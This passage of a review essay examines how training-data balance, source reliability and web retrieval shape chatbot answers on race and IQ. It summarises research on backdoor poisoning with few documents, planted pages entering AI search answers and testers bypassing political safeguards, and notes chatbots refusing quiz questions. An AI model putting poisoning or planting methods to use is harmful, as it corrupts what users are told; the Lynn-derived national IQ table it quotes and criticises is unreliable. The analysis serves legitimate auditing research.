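If style had no effect, each figure would be about 50%. The newspaper version kept its lead over the novel version even when the test sentences were written like a novel, so the model was not simply matching the style of the question. Across a series of Pythia models, newspapers' lead over social media grew with model size, reaching 77.3% in a model with 6.9 billion parameters.

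If the same holds in pretraining, forum posts about race and IQ should have less influence than their share of the text suggests. Articles in *Mankind Quarterly* should benefit from their scholarly form, as they probably do when a quality classifier scores them. But each version of a fact appeared equally often in the experiment, so it doesn't show how much volume a formal style can outweigh. Three forum posts for every newspaper article might well be enough to reverse the result.

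Li and colleagues then asked where such preferences come from. They invented two groups of newspapers, A and B, and gave them conflicting biographies of invented people, each opening with a phrase that named its source. For some of these people, extra biographies without a source matched group A's version far more often than group B's. The others had only one biography from each group. After training, the model tended to give group A's version the higher probability for these people too. It had generalised from how often group A matched the rest of the text. When the extra biographies matched both groups equally often, neither group's version had an advantage.

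The same method could undo the effect of style. When extra text agreed with newspapers and novels equally often, the preference for newspapers disappeared, and when it agreed with the novels nine times as often, the preference reversed. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) propose a similar effect in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*.

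A model might learn an outlet's claims about race and IQ more strongly if the outlet's text on other subjects agrees with the rest of the corpus. This could help or hurt fringe outlets. The Unz Review's Holocaust denial contradicts an enormous amount of other text, while a fringe newsletter that reports test scores and census figures accurately would agree with the rest of the corpus far more often. But if most text on race and IQ is fringe, mainstream outlets are the ones that disagree with the majority on that subject. It is unclear whether that disagreement would affect a model more than their agreement with the corpus on other subjects. The experiments used invented people and continued training on a finished model, so they cannot settle this.

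### Groups of authors who tend to be right

A model may also learn to recognise groups of authors. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest that reliable authors share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model could use these features to form what they call a truthful persona, and then continue a prompt as the persona that seems to fit it would.

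A question alone partly predicts whether a model's answer will be truthful. Joshi and colleagues gave a model questions that tend to attract popular misconceptions and trained a simple classifier on its internal activity before it began to answer. The classifier predicted whether the answer would be truthful with up to about 70% accuracy, and did much better on questions about economics than on questions about stereotypes. Careful authors avoid blunt questions about race and IQ, so a model may likewise associate those questions with the sort of author who does answer them.

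Joshi and colleagues also trained the model on truthful answers to some of these questions and tested it on unrelated ones. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% by an automatic rating and from 32% to 58% by human rating. Training on false answers reduced it to 10% by the automatic rating and 7% by human rating. Post-training could therefore change a model's answers about race and IQ even if none of the examples mentioned the subject. The effect was less convincing on a separate set of misconceptions, where truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

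They then built a miniature corpus to find out what kind of training text makes this happen. It contained equations labelled by author, and every operator had a true meaning and a false one. In one version, some authors used the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time, and others at most 20%. A small model trained on this text correctly extended a reliable author's habits to an operator that author had never used. In another version, each of the main authors was reliable on some operators and unreliable on others. The model had no consistent pattern to extend, and it gave false answers even for the most reliable author.

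Text on race and IQ may resemble this mixed version more than the tidy one. Both sides publish in journals and on blogs, so a text's formality and outlet are unreliable guides to which side it takes. Authors with good records on other aspects of intelligence can also disagree about race and IQ. A persona that helps a model reject vaccine myths may therefore not help it much on this topic.

The miniature model also appeared to compute both the true and the false answer to an equation before producing either. A classifier could read both answers from the model's internal activity far more accurately than it could read the answer to an unrelated equation. If larger models do something similar, a corpus with plenty of text from both sides would teach a model both accounts of the score gaps, and the prompt would influence which one it gave. Joshi and colleagues did not test this in a large model,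 and their training data explicitly labeled its authors, which web text usually does not.

### Rare facts and small numbers of documents

People on every side have written about general questions of race and IQ, but they may not have done so for narrower ones. Lynn's estimate of the average IQ in a small country might appear in a few dozen documents, most of them by people who accept his figures. Models learn facts less reliably when few documents mention them. Krestnikov cites earlier studies that linked a model's accuracy on a fact to the number of documents about it, including Kandpal and colleagues' *Large language models struggle to learn long-tail knowledge* (2023).

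What a model does learn about obscure facts also seems easier to override. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tested five models with prompts that contained a document contradicting what they had learned. The models were generally more likely to follow the document when the fact was obscure, as measured by views of the relevant Wikipedia page. The contradicting text was in the prompt, not the training data, so the result applies mostly to chatbots that search the web.

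More documents make a model more likely to believe a claim, but with diminishing returns. In an experiment in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), a model was trained further on documents about 40 false facts, and its rate of belief in them was 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100, and 0.32 with 500. An advocate who has published 100 posts making the same argument may therefore add little with the next 400. The rate stayed well below one half, perhaps because the model had already learned a great deal that conflicted with the new claims.

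Small amounts of text can have a much larger effect when nothing else in the corpus competes with them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The number of malicious documents needed to create a backdoor stayed nearly constant, whereas earlier work had assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the corpus. The largest corpus was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the share of malicious documents needed was about one forty-third as large.

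This result is consistent with the frequency account. If a trigger occurs only in the malicious documents, they make up 100% of the text containing it, however large the rest of the corpus is. That is a data void in the original sense. A phrase coined by advocates of the hereditarian claim would also be a data void until other people began to use it. If only 300 fringe documents contained the phrase, and 100 mainstream documents then discussed it, the fringe share for that phrase would drop from 100% to 75%.

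The comparison is limited, because a backdoor doesn't have to overcome any contrary text. Most questions about race and IQ use words such as "race", "intelligence" and "genes", which occur in millions of documents by all kinds of authors. A few hundred consistent documents would probably have little effect on the answers to those questions unless something else, such as a distinctive phrase or an obscure statistic, connected the documents with the prompt.

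## What chatbots say about race and IQ, from training and from web search

A chatbot can answer a question about race and IQ from its training, or it can search the web and summarise the pages it finds. Direct tests of answers from training are hard to find, and the closest ones concern dialect, medicine and politics. Web search clearly failed at least once, in 2024, when three AI search products answered questions about countries' average IQs with material from Richard Lynn's disputed dataset.

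### Answers from training

Users sometimes post their conversations with chatbots, and two examples from 2025 go against hereditarian work. A personal blog, mikaelcovey1 (2025), reproduces what appears to be a chatbot's reply to someone who had argued with it. The reply says that neither side has proved its case, but that a claim needs "strong, reproducible evidence" before science treats it as valid. It says scientists therefore don't accept the genetic explanation, although nobody has disproved it. A hereditarian could object that the same standard would also count against a wholly environmental explanation.

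*ChatGPT Recommends Retraction of Racist Article in the Journal “Intelligence”* (2025), a post on the blog Replication Index, is the other example. It describes a conversation with ChatGPT about whether the journal should retract a 2010 paper by Lynn and Meisenberg, which argued that national IQs are valid because they correlate with skin colour. ChatGPT recommended retraction. But the blogger had already asked the journal to retract the paper in 2020, and it refused (Replication Index, 2020). If the prompt revealed that the blogger wanted a retraction, ChatGPT may simply have agreed. People also tend to post conversations that support their own point, so neither example shows how often chatbots answer this way.

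The closest systematic test is in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). It gave five language models texts in African American English and Standard American English, and had them judge whether the speakers had a high or low IQ. A typical prompt quoted the text and ended with "The person's IQ is", leaving the model to supply the next word. A model may favour "low" or "high" whatever the text, so the study adjusted the probabilities of the two words for that preference. All five models classified speakers of African American English as low-IQ more often.

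The prompts never mentioned race or genes, so this result does not show how the models would explain the score gaps. The models may have learned the association from reports of average test scores, which both sides accept, or from text that mocks the dialect. The result does suggest that an audit should go beyond direct questions, because a chatbot trained to answer carefully when a user asks about race may still judge people differently when race is only implied.

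Early ChatGPT had a similar weakness when writing code. *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* (2023) describes reports that the chatbot wrote programs that rated people's ability by race and gender. One prompt asked for a function to check whether someone would be a good scientist, given their race and gender. ChatGPT's measures against harmful language at the time did not always work, perhaps because a programming task looks so different from a question about race.

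### Medicine and politics

Race-based medicine is a useful comparison because some of its false claims have known correct answers. Fortune (2023) reported that researchers asked chatbots about differences in skin thickness between Black and white people and how to calculate a Black man's lung capacity. The correct answers are the same for people of any race, but the chatbots repeated false information about differences. These errors are close to what the data void hypothesis predicts, because old medical claims can remain in a lot of text after specialists have abandoned them.

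*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management* (2026) tested four open-weight models on six cases written for the study and did not find the racial or sex disparities that other studies have documented in how people assess pain. No difference remained statistically significant after correction, whether the prompt stated the patient's race and sex or only implied them with a name. One apparent pattern seemed to come from a single name.

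The evidence on opioid decisions was weaker. With only six cases, the study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. A larger set of 50 cases was also inconclusive, because the reference answer was the same in every one. The prompts were also short, unlike real medical records, and asked for brief answers.

The 2023 and 2026 results do not form a trend, because the earlier study tested models on supposed facts and the later one tested their decisions about patients. A model could give the wrong formula for lung capacity and still treat every patient alike. Answers about race and IQ are harder to audit than either, because the two sides would not agree on which answers about causes are correct.

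Audits of political answers have a similar difficulty, and chatbots can also decline to answer. Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots, five mainstream and two overtly political. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer questions in two of the quizzes. The other chatbots also had safeguards against taking political positions, but the testers easily got around them. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the only chatbot whose answers had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted.

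Chatbots' answers can change over time for many reasons, including a new model or new instructions, so an audit needs repeated measurements. According to Fortune (2025), researchers studying the 2024 US presidential election put 12,000 election-related questions to a dozen models almost every day and collected more than 16 million responses. An audit of race and IQ would need far fewer questions.

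### How to tell whether post-training hides an imbalance

Suppose a chatbot gives environmental answers about race and IQ, although most of the text on the subject in its training corpus is hereditarian. Post-training might have hidden the effect of this imbalance in direct answers but left it in answers to less obvious questions. It might instead have removed the effect, or reversed it so that the model favours the environmental claim throughout. Researchers can't tell which of these happened from the chatbot's direct answers alone.

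A comparison of base and post-trained models from an open family such as OLMo would be more informative. Researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Count the documents in the corpus that support each claim, separately for each common way of asking the question.
2. Have the base model complete sentences such as "The main reason for the gap in average scores is" many times, and label the completions by claim.
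3. Put the same sentences to the post-trained model, along with direct questions.
4. Give both models indirect tasks, such as choosing which of several proposed studies of the gap deserves funding.
5. Record refusals and neutral answers separately.

The table below shows how the results might look if 70% of the relevant text were hereditarian. All the figures are invented. Each figure in the table is the share of hereditarian answers among answers that take a side.

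| Model | Direct questions | Indirect tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70% | 70% |
| Post-training hides the imbalance | 10% | 65% |
| Post-training removes it | 50% | 50% |
| Post-training reverses it | 10% | 10% |

If an indirect task is to continue a thread from a white nationalist forum, a model that writes hereditarian posts has only predicted correctly what the forum's users would write. Having the model choose between research proposals is a better test because it doesn't require the model to imitate anyone.

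Refusals can make the same model look very different on two reasonable measures. Suppose a chatbot refuses 900 of 1,000 questions and gives 70 hereditarian answers and 30 environmental ones. Hereditarian answers are then 70% of those that take a side, which describes what the model has learned, but only 7% of all responses, which describes what its users are likely to see.

A developer's rules for contested questions would also affect the results. If the chatbot had to refuse such questions, its refusals would hide any imbalance in the corpus. If it had to report what most specialists think, it might contradict a fringe majority in the corpus, provided the model could identify the specialists' view. If it had to set out both sides at equal length, it would give the same answer whether the corpus was evenly split or 90% hereditarian. This might seem fair to users, but it would misrepresent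 specialist opinion if that opinion is as one-sided as Turkheimer and his co-authors believe.

Base OLMo 3 already matched its training text on the policy issues that Ceron and colleagues studied. Post-training may change the answers more on race and IQ, since developers probably regard the topic as more sensitive than the size of the welfare state.

### National IQs in AI search results

Patrik Hermansson, a researcher at Hope not Hate, searched for the average IQs of different countries while investigating the revival of race science. People of Color in Tech (2024) reports that Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries in its search results, showed him figures derived from Lynn's work. The magazine Wired confirmed this and found that Microsoft's Copilot and the AI search engine Perplexity also referred to Lynn when asked similar questions.

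These products use retrieval-augmented generation. Software turns the user's question into a web search, selects some of the results and adds their text to the model's prompt, and the model writes an answer from them. The products therefore probably copied the figures rather than making them up. Tech Policy Press describes a similar case from May 2024, in which Copilot's account of a film that denied climate change repeated the film's claims and linked to real pages for all of them. Links let a reader check where a claim came from, but the claim may still be false.

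Microsoft gave the same explanation as Google, a shortage of high-quality pages, which is plausible here. Someone who searches for the average IQ of Sierra Leone wants a number, and Lynn's dataset supplies one. Critics who think the evidence can't support a number don't publish one. They write about sampling and test conditions instead, often without naming Sierra Leone, so a search engine may not treat their work as an answer.

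Other sites then repeat Lynn's numbers. Population Review's *The WorldPopulationReview IQ Data Controversy, Explained* says that a web ranking called "Average IQ by Country" relies mainly on a 2019 version of the dataset by Lynn and David Becker, with additional data from online surveys whose participants chose to take part. The Greek news site Gazzetta, in *Οι χώρες με το υψηλότερο και χαμηλότερο IQ* ("The countries with the highest and lowest IQ"), published figures from the same two authors, including these:

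| Country | Average IQ according to Lynn and Becker |
|---|---|
| Japan | 106.48 |
| Germany | 100.74 |
| Greece | 90.77 |
| Ghana | 58.16 |
| Sierra Leone | 45.07 |
| Liberia | 45.07 |
| Nepal | 42.99 |

If an AI search product retrieved the ranking, the Greek article and an advocate's newsletter, it would find three pages that agree but share a single source.

The Greek article also shows why a count of claims about causes could miss this problem. It repeats, to two decimal places, the same numbers that hereditarians use. But it explains that living conditions strongly affect IQ and links the lowest scores to poor access to education and health care, so the count would probably class it as an environmental explanation from a mainstream outlet.

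Those numbers are hard to believe. On a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a score of 45.07 is about 3.7 standard deviations below average. If scores follow a bell curve, only about one person in 8,000 in the reference population would score that low. If scores in Sierra Leone had the same spread around 45.07, about 95% of its people would score below 70, a level that clinicians commonly use as one sign of intellectual disability. Unsuitable tests or samples are a far more likely explanation. Sierra Leone and Liberia also have identical figures, which suggests that at least one figure did not come from separate testing in that country.

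### The dispute over Lynn's dataset

Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen first published their national IQ estimates in 2002. According to Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of ‘fundamentally flawed’ database*, a 2010 critique could not reproduce the low estimates for African countries and called Lynn's selection of data "unsystematic". Rebecca Sear, a psychologist at Brunel University of London, says some countries' samples included too many rural people or children to represent the population. In her view, the database has no scientific merit.

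The main defence concerns which studies to include. In 2010, Lynn debated the average IQ of sub-Saharan Africa with Jelte Wicherts, a methodologist at Tilburg University who co-wrote the critique published that year. Carl (2025) writes in *Are Richard Lynn's national IQ estimates flawed* that Lynn put the average closer to 70 and Wicherts closer to 80. Wicherts suggested that Lynn had left out studies simply because they found higher scores. Lynn replied that those studies had tested unrepresentative elites, such as pupils at private schools. Carl says that neither side conceded much.

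The choice of studies can change the average considerably. Suppose, as an invented example, that eight studies find an average IQ of 70 and two studies of private schools find 100. The average of all ten is 76, and without the private schools it is 70. Excluding them could be reasonable if their pupils are unusually privileged. But a researcher should set the rule before seeing the scores and apply it equally to samples that are unusually deprived. The 2010 critique called Lynn's methods "too unspecific to allow replication", meaning that other researchers could not check whether he had done this.

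Even Lynn's estimate of about 70 for the region is well above the figures for Ghana and Sierra Leone in the later table. Individual countries can fall below a regional average, but a national average of 45 would need other evidence to be credible.

Becker has since updated the dataset. Wicherts accepts that Becker dealt with some of the methodological problems, but says the new versions inherited many of the basic flaws and remain biased towards what Lynn expected to find. He advises against using them in peer-reviewed research until somebody has validated them rigorously.

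Another defence is that a dataset with errors may still rank countries roughly correctly. Christopher Hassall and Thomas Sherratt, who used Lynn and Vanhanen's data in a 2011 paper on statistical methods, told Retraction Watch (*Do some IQ data need a 'public health warning?'*, 2024) that their analysis gave the same conclusions with PISA, an international test of school pupils, which they consider a robust dataset. This supports some analyses that depend on relative differences, but it gives little support to the individual figures, which are what a chatbot's users see. Taking another 20 points off every score below 80 would leave the order of the countries unchanged but put the low figures much further from the truth. PISA scores also depend heavily on schooling, so agreement with them does not favour a genetic explanation.

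In the newsletter essay *Bad Science, Good Politics*, shaemclaughlin argues that Lynn's dataset is also politically useful, because it gives the "human biodiversity" movement the appearance of evidence it needs.

### What retractions have changed

Critics have had some success in getting journals to retract papers that used the dataset. *Proceedings of the Royal Society B* heard the criticisms in July 2023 and decided in January 2024 to retract a 2010 article by Christopher Eppig and colleagues. Eppig and his colleagues acknowledged at least some of the flaws in the data but maintained that their inferences were reliable. The editors cited the problems in the data and the potential harm of portraying some populations as having below-normal intelligence. The second reason leaves them open to the complaint that they applied a different standard because of the subject, although they said the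 problems in the data were enough to call the conclusions into question.

The retracted article argued that infectious diseases lower national IQs because a growing child uses energy to fight them that would otherwise go to building the brain. This is an environmental explanation, so removing every paper that relied on Lynn's data would remove environmental as well as hereditarian text, and counting all such papers as support for the hereditarian claim would be misleading.

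The call for retractions widened in June 2024, when Samorodnitsky and colleagues published their STAT article about Lynn's work. That December, the Guardian article *IQ papers of British 'race scientist' under review after calls for retraction* (Devlin and Pegg, 2024) reported that the publisher Elsevier was reviewing its decision to publish his research. Elsevier provides access to more than 100 of Lynn's papers, including several versions of the dataset. In late 2025 the company told Retraction Watch that work with outside scientists on the dataset's flaws was "nearing completion".

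By then, Sear had written to editors at 18 journals and had a list of 174 studies that used the data, but her campaign had produced only two retractions. The second came in November 2025, when *Cross-Cultural Research* withdrew a 2023 paper on electromagnetic causes of gender inequality. The subjects of the two papers show how far the dataset has spread beyond research on race. One researcher, who described their work as being on growth and development, told Retraction Watch that they had used the figures without fully understanding the controversy and had since stopped.

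Retractions may do little to change what chatbots say. A retraction notice on a journal's website doesn't alter the copies of the numbers on ranking sites and news pages, and an AI search product may retrieve one of those copies without the notice. The notice also doesn't affect a model that has already learned the numbers. Retractions would help more if search engines demoted pages that repeat the retracted data.

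Google has meanwhile changed the models behind its Overviews. The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) describes an analysis of 4,326 searches in which the Overviews were accurate 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3. Google disputes both figures because another AI model marked the answers and the questions came from SimpleQA, a benchmark that Google says contains wrong target answers. The questions were also meant to have one correct answer, whereas the right response to a search for a national IQ may be that no sound figure exists. The overall improvement therefore doesn't show whether the Overviews now handle those searches better.

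AI summaries are sometimes better than the search results around them. ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, simulated searches by people interested in conspiracy theories. For a search about "15-minute cities" and control, the AI Overview explained the planning idea and described the critics' concerns as a backlash. The ordinary results for such queries included YouTube videos and Facebook posts promoting the conspiracy theories.

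### Experiments with false claims and planted pages

Experiments on other subjects give some idea of how often chatbots repeat material from a data void. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of answers to relevant questions. NewsGuard suggested that Russian actors were "grooming" language models by filling the web with text for them to learn from or retrieve.

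Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, tested this explanation. On April 22, 2025, they gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned well-known false claims that reputable media had debunked, and five closely matched obscure details from Pravda stories. They gave each chatbot every prompt four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, for a total of 416 responses.

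Only 21 responses, or 5%, supported a false claim. About two-thirds of these came from Gemini, which supported false claims in 13.5% of its responses. Gemini was also the least consistent. Its responses to the same prompt differed in 17% of instances on average, compared with 3 to 4% for the other chatbots, so repeating a test of Gemini could have given a noticeably different impression.

Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 responses, or 8%. Nearly all came from Copilot, where roughly three in ten of the 104 responses had such a link. Four of the 34 used the link to support a false claim. Of the other 30, about two-thirds cautioned that the claim was unverified or connected it with known disinformation, but about a third presented the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports". That framing could be a problem for race and IQ too, because a chatbot's attempt at balance might give a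 fringe page the same standing as a scientific review.

All 34 links appeared in response to NewsGuard's very specific prompts or the researchers' own obscure prompts, and none appeared in the 96 responses about well-known claims. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the results better than grooming does, because successful grooming should have affected answers to broader questions too.

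However, a void and manipulation can occur together. For example, the Pravda network might make up a story about a supposed laboratory in Armenia, a subject nobody else has covered. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create voids deliberately. The 416 responses in their experiment also came from just 13 prompts on a single day, so different prompts might have changed the percentages substantially.

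They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for choosing obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting claims that a chatbot flagged as disinformation together with claims it repeated as true. The difference between 33% and 5% therefore doesn't mean that chatbots improved between March and April.

Guerra and colleagues measured how easily a single new page could enter a chatbot's answer. They created 56 data voids, published one page for each and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The planted page appeared in some form in 31% of all test conditions, and in 42.3% of those where it was on a site with medium or high visibility. In most of these cases the chatbot used the page's content and linked to it. In 1.4% of all conditions it gave only the link.

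Of the planted content that chatbots cited or used, 26.8% carried a warning. Such content appeared in 29.6% of conditions, so it seems to have appeared without a warning in about 22% of all conditions. Skeptical questions slightly reduced the success rate and increased warnings, but the study found no large effect of a question's tone or the choice of chatbot.

| Study | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
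| NewsGuard's report | False Pravda claims that chatbots repeated, including some they flagged | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Responses that supported a false claim | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Responses that linked to a Pravda site | 8% |
| Guerra and colleagues | Test conditions in which a planted page appeared | 31% |

The rate for planted pages is probably high because they had little competition. The prompts also contained the key words of each void, as if somebody had encouraged the user to look them up. A general question about race and IQ has thousands of competing pages, so one new blog post should rarely affect the answer. A question about a newly coined hereditarian slogan or the average IQ of a small country would be more like the voids in the experiment. As with training text, the wording of the question may matter more than the overall balance of text on the subject.

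### Grokipedia and machine-written text

Chatbots can also write the pages that other chatbots retrieve. On October 27, 2025, Elon Musk launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written largely by AI, as an alternative to Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change*, collected 883,858 of its articles within days and compared them with Wikipedia's. They found that Grokipedia cited the Unz Review 227 times, VDARE 107 times and Stormfront 42 times. Wikipedia cited the Unz Review and VDARE at most once each and never cited Stormfront.

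Other figures in the study imply that Grokipedia has around 40 million citations, so VDARE and Stormfront together account for only about four in every million. The counts also cover articles on every subject, and an article about white nationalism might have good reason to link to a white nationalist site. But Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia cited such sources without any caveat about their reliability.

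The difference from Wikipedia was larger on controversial subjects. Of 2,056 Grokipedia articles on topics that Wikipedia lists as controversial, 21.7% cited at least one source blacklisted by Wikipedia's editors, compared with 5.5% of all Grokipedia articles. Their wording had also moved further from Wikipedia's, and a sample of the articles that differed most included "Racism in the United States". Grokipedia has more poor sources partly because it is longer, with nearly twice as many citations as Wikipedia overall. But blacklisted sources also made up a larger share of its citations, about 0.1% against 0.04%.

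Some of the citations are links to conversations with Grok that users of the social network X had shared. The study counted 1,050 of these links. In one conversation, a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt, and a claim from the reply appeared near the beginning of his Grokipedia article, with the conversation cited as its source. The same could happen with race and IQ if a user asked a leading question and shared the answer. A Grokipedia article could cite that answer, and another chatbot could then retrieve the article and treat it as independent evidence.

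Grokipedia's text could also enter training corpora. Its encyclopedic style should help it pass a quality classifier, and Triedman and Mantzarlis have published nearly all of it for researchers to download. Deduplication would remove some of the articles that copy Wikipedia word for word, but it would be more likely to keep those that Grok rewrote, which have weaker sources. Of the articles without a notice crediting Wikipedia, 11.7% cite a blacklisted source, compared with 0.9% of the Wikipedia articles on the same subjects.

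## What balance a corpus should have

A developer can change how much a model learns from one kind of text by sampling it more or less often in training. People disagree about what balance to aim for in text on race and IQ. A developer could keep the web's own proportions, give each claim an equal share, follow expert opinion, follow the evidence, or favour reliable sources whatever they claim. These targets can produce very different mixes. Even for expert opinion alone, the hereditarian share ranges from about half to more than four-fifths depending on how the surveys are read, and opponents of the claim would put it far lower.

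### The web as it stands

Keeping the web's proportions spares the developer from judging who is right and gives researchers a model that reflects what people write. A defender could also cite the wisdom of crowds. The Victorian scientist Francis Galton collected guesses of an ox's weight at a cattle market and found that their average was within 1% of the true weight. *Survey of Expert Opinion on Intelligence* (Rindermann, Becker and Coyle, 2016) cites Galton's result to support polling experts, but it might seem to support polling the web as well.

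Web text on race and IQ is poorly suited to averaging. Averaging people's guesses works well when each person guesses once and their errors are independent. On the web, a weekly newsletter writer in effect guesses 52 times a year, while a psychologist who never writes about the subject doesn't guess at all. Writers also copy one another's figures. Many pages, for example, repeat Lynn's national IQs.

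No training corpus has the web's proportions of fringe and mainstream text, because crawler access and filtering change them. A developer who declines to set a target keeps the balance that those steps produced.

### Equal shares

Rowe (2005) comes closest to arguing for equal shares. He proposes that researchers start by treating genetic and environmental explanations of the Black-white gap as about equally probable. An equal split is easy to state and check, and neither side could complain that the other outnumbered it.

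But Rowe's proposal concerns the prior, the probability a researcher assigns before looking at the evidence. If the evidence is four times as likely under one explanation as under the other, equal priors become probabilities of 80% and 20%. A corpus that always gave each side half of the text would not reflect what researchers had learned from the evidence.

The result also depends on how the developer divides up the claims. If there are two, that genes play some part and that they play none, each gets 50%. If there are three, that the cause is all environment, all genes or a mixture, two involve genes, so the hereditarian share rises to 67%. Adding a fourth, that nobody has enough evidence to say, lowers the hereditarian share to 50% and the environmental share to 25%.

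### What experts have said in surveys

Following expert opinion seems sensible, since experts have presumably read more of the evidence than a developer has. News coverage may not be a good substitute for asking them. Snyderman (1988), in *The IQ Controversy, the Media and Public Policy*, argues that the educated public's idea of what experts think comes more from the general intellectual climate than from the experts.

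That book draws on the best-known survey, which Snyderman and Rothman, in *Survey of Expert Opinion on Intelligence and Aptitude Testing*, reported in 1987. In September 1984 they posted questionnaires to 1,020 members of scholarly organisations. Of these, 720 belonged to groups concerned with educational research, testing, and developmental, educational or school psychology. Another 60 were members of the Behavior Genetics Association, and the rest were sociologists, cognitive scientists, and counselling or industrial psychologists. They received 661 completed questionnaires, a response rate of 65%. On the cause of the Black-white gap, the answers were as follows:

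| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Both genes and environment | 45% |
| Entirely environment | 15% |
| Entirely genes | 1% |
| Not enough data for a reasonable opinion | 24% |
| No answer | 14% |

Snyderman and Rothman say that a majority considered the gap partly hereditary. But only 46% of all respondents gave an answer that included genes, and the share reaches a majority (53%) only when those who skipped the question are excluded. The answer "both" also covers a psychologist who attributes 2% of the gap to genes and one who attributes 98%.

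Rindermann and his colleagues instead asked what percentage of the Black-white IQ gap was due to genes. Between May 2013 and March 2014 they invited 1,345 people to an online survey, mainly recent authors in journals on intelligence, cognition and education, along with members of the International Society for Intelligence Research. They received 265 responses (20%), many of them incomplete. *2013 survey of expert opinion on intelligence*, a set of slides by Rindermann, Coyle and Becker (2013), gives interim results. The average answer was 47%, with a standard deviation of 31 points. Of the respondents, 17% attributed none of the gap to genes and 5% attributed all of it.

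The team's final figures, published in 2020, are similar. On average, respondents attributed 49% of the gap to genes. Some 43% attributed more than half of it to genes, 40% attributed more than half to the environment, and 17% split it evenly. Only 86 people, about 6% of those invited, seem to have answered this question.

Other surveys also found disagreement. Reeve (2008) reports that specialists in mental abilities agreed that tests of general intelligence are mostly free of racial bias but reached no consensus on race differences. In the newest survey, Clark and colleagues asked psychology professors about ten conclusions, and the one about genes and racial differences was among the most divisive, according to PsyPost's *Psychology professors often self-censor on controversial topics, study finds*. The Psychologist reports that for every conclusion, some professors were completely certain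 it was true and others completely certain it was false. Most of those professors don't study intelligence, so the survey measures opinion in psychology as a whole.

### Whether the respondents represent the field

Snyderman and Rothman telephoned 40 of the people who had not replied. Twenty-three said they were too busy, 12 felt unqualified, and only 6 objected to the questionnaire. Their answers did not differ significantly from respondents' answers, but the comparison covered only questions that at least half of the 40 would answer. A bigger problem is the choice of experts. Someone who designs school tests may know a lot about measurement but little about genetics. The survey also took place long before researchers could compare whole genomes.

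Non-response is a much more serious problem for the later survey. Its critics argue that it overrepresents hereditarians who attend the intelligence society's conferences. They point out that respondents rated the blog of Steve Sailer, a commentator with hereditarian views, as the most accurate news source on intelligence, though only 26 rated it. Becker, one of the survey's three authors, later updated Lynn's dataset.

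Rindermann and colleagues admit that self-selection could have biased their survey's results, but say they saw no sign of political bias in who took part. Three researchers whom websites sometimes describe as conservative also declined. The survey took 40 to 90 minutes, which may have put off people of every opinion. Rindermann and colleagues also suggest that there are few real experts to ask, estimating that only 20 to 50 scientists study international differences in intelligence. That is fewer than the 71 people who answered the survey's questions on the topic.

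Non-response could skew the survey's result substantially. Suppose only 20% of researchers in the field attribute most of the gap to genes, but they are three times as likely as their colleagues to answer. They would make up 0.20 × 3 / (0.20 × 3 + 0.80) = 43% of respondents, the figure in the 2020 survey. If they were instead half as likely to answer, perhaps because they feared exposure, they would have to make up 60% of the field to produce the same 43%. Nobody knows how response rates varied by opinion, so the survey is compatible with both 20% and 60%.

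### Statements by professional bodies

Professional bodies have been more cautious than the respondents. After the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, an American Psychological Association task force wrote *Intelligence: Knowns and Unknowns* (1996). According to Wikipedia's summary, the report acknowledged the gap in average scores but found no adequate environmental or genetic explanation for it. But the task force did not treat the two explanations as equally well supported, saying that the little direct evidence available did not favour the genetic one.

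Geneticists' societies have mostly addressed questions other than how much of the IQ gap comes from genes. In 2018 the American Society of Human Genetics denounced attempts to use genetics to support racial supremacy and rejected the idea that humans fall into biologically distinct races. This undermines one of Murray's premises, but the society didn't estimate the genetic share of the gap.

Surveys and official statements could differ for several reasons. A committee needs wording that all its members will sign, which favours statements about what nobody knows. Rindermann and colleagues argue that anonymous answers are more honest because respondents don't have to fear retribution. That may be true of the people who respond, but anonymity doesn't make the sample representative.

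### One corpus, several targets

Suppose a developer wants 1,000 documents that each take a side on the cause of the Black-white IQ gap, with the sides represented in proportion to expert opinion. The number of documents for each side depends on which survey the developer chooses and how they sort the answers.

| Basis for the target | Rule for sorting opinions | Hereditarian documents | Environmental documents |
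|---|---|---|---|
| Snyderman and Rothman | Any genetic part against none | 754 | 246 |
| Rindermann and colleagues, interim results | Any genetic part against none | 830 | 170 |
| Rindermann and colleagues, final results | Mostly genes against mostly environment | 518 | 482 |
| A consensus against the claim, taken as 90% | Experts who reject it against those who accept it | 100 | 900 |

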